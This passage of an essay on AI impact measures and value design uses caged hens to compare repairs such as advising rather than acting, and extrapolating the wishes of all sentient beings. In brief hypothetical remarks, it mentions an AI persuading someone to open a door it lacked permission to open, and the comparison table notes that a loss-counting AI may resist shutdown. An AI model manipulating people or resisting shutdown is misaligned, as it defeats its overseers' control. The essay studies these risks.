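An AI could be cautious about changing the barn but still say what is wrong with it. It would tell the farmer how the hens live and what an open barn would cost, then leave the decision to her. People could then reform the barn without having to trust the AI to do it.

However, advice has effects too. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) study how an AI's actions affect what others know and believe. For example, an AI that changes someone's password without telling them locks them out, even though it damages nothing physical. They extend a method for avoiding physical side effects so that it also avoids some epistemic ones, but they consider harmful effects on belief an important unsolved problem.

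If a penalty covers every effect on people's beliefs and choices, it also discourages useful advice. Suppose the farmer has a 5% chance of opening the cages this year, and a clear report on the hens would raise it to 30%. A penalty on changes in probability, like the one Armstrong and Levinstein proposed, would assign the report an impact of 0.25. A report the farmer ignored would have an impact of zero, so the penalty would increase with the advice's influence on the farmer.

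Exempting all speech creates the opposite problem. An AI without permission to open a door could persuade someone else to open it, or to do something much worse. A reasonable compromise might exempt true and relevant information that the farmer can check, but not pressure or deception. Designers would still have to decide what is relevant, and true facts can mislead when they are chosen selectively.

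Commercial pressure may also remove this kind of advice. Someone who asks for an omelette recipe and gets a comment on caged hens may rate the answer poorly. If developers train a model on such ratings, it may learn to leave out such comments, even if no one at the company intended that.

The AI might be able to help the hens without understanding their welfare, by publishing plain records, such as how many dead birds it removes each day, and letting people judge them. This is probably the safest of these repairs, because it adds little to the AI's power. But it helps the hens only if someone with the authority to act reads the records and cares.

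### Giving the hens a say

A more ambitious answer is to change whose wishes determine the AI's values. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, proposed that a superintelligent AI should do what humans would agree on if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition extends the idea to all sentient beings, meaning those that can have good or bad experiences.

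The AI would build a detailed model of each mind and work out what that mind would want with more knowledge and more time to think. It would then act on the wishes that the improved models had in common. It would change only the models, so it wouldn't have to alter the actual minds. Any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient would have a say. Future beings would get a say once they existed. Otherwise the AI could create an enormous number of digital minds with trivial wishes and satisfy those instead.

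The argument for this extension compares hens to women in a hypothetical case where an AI extrapolates only men's wishes. After enough reflection, men might want the AI to treat women fairly, but women would have good reason not to rely on that. Hens have even less reason to rely on human reflection, given how people treat them now. The AI also can't settle who gets a say by consulting everyone, because it first needs to know who counts as "everyone".

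Opponents have several replies. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that many people already care about animals, so an AI that served human preferences would give animals some weight. He also finds it hard to justify building an AI that cares more about animals than people do. Yudkowsky has called including animals unfair to people who don't want them included, since it favors those who do. Both objections assume that humans are entitled to decide how much hens count, which is the point in dispute. They are more convincing as practical warnings, because if most people reject the proposal, trying to impose it could cause a backlash that leaves animals worse off.

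Yudkowsky also worries that nobody knows what an extrapolated animal would want. Predators, for instance, might want to keep killing. The usual answer is that their prey would also have a say and would strongly object. Their objections would make a violent result less likely, but we still wouldn't know what a hen would want after learning to reason about ethics, and her wishes by then might reveal little about the hen now in the cage.

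If every being's wishes counted equally, the barn's 10,000 hens would outvote the farmer, and insects could outvote all of them. Someone would have to choose how much weight to give each being's wishes, just as with caring coefficients.

Mistakes could also be much worse than with a modest AI. A system that valued digital minds but misread their suffering might create vast numbers of miserable ones. An error that reversed the sign of its goal would make it work against every sentient being's wishes. Even the argument for the proposal therefore includes the caveat that trying to implement it may not be best, all things considered.

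Nobody knows how to build such a system, but helping the hens in the barn doesn't require one. Designers could add a measure of the hens' welfare to the AI's values and leave its exact weight uncertain. As before, a risk-averse planner would then have a reason to open the cages. This narrower change keeps the AI cautious, but it helps only the beings whose welfare someone thought to include.

### The barn under each repair

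| Repair | Does it permit release? | Who must notice the hens? | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only losses | Yes, if the AI could cage the hens again | Nobody, but release then depends on the AI's task | The AI may resist shutdown |
| Ask before changing anything | Only if the person asked agrees | Whoever answers | Permission for crowding removes existing protection |
| Consider what others can do | Yes, if hens are included and improvements count | Whoever lists the others and sets their weights | Wrong weights, or an AI that avoids finishing |
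| Advise but don't act | Yes, once people decide on it | The AI, or people who read its records | Manipulation, or advice that nobody follows |
| Extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings | Probably | Whoever decides what might be sentient | Drastic action based on a mistaken model |

### Does someone always have to notice first?

The table slightly overstates how much the hens' benefit depends on some person or system recognizing that they matter. If open barns became cheaper to run, an AI that counted only losses would let the hens out to save money, even if nobody had thought about the hens. But the AI would cage them again if prices changed, so they would have benefited by luck, without being protected.

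A harder test is a general rule written without hens in mind. The considerate AI needs only a range of interests that others might have, not a list of names. Designers could tell it to consider anything that appears to pursue goals. That would include a hen that keeps pushing at a cage door, even if the designers had never heard of battery farming. But the rule might also include a robot vacuum cleaner and miss an animal that suffers without moving.

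So people don't have to identify every excluded group in advance. They can give the AI a broad test and let it find beings they overlooked, or have it publish records that others can use to find them later. But the system can't deliberately protect the hens if their suffering doesn't count as a reason to act at any stage. A test for suffering could supply that reason, but someone would have to write it, and beings that failed it would be no better protected than the hens are now.
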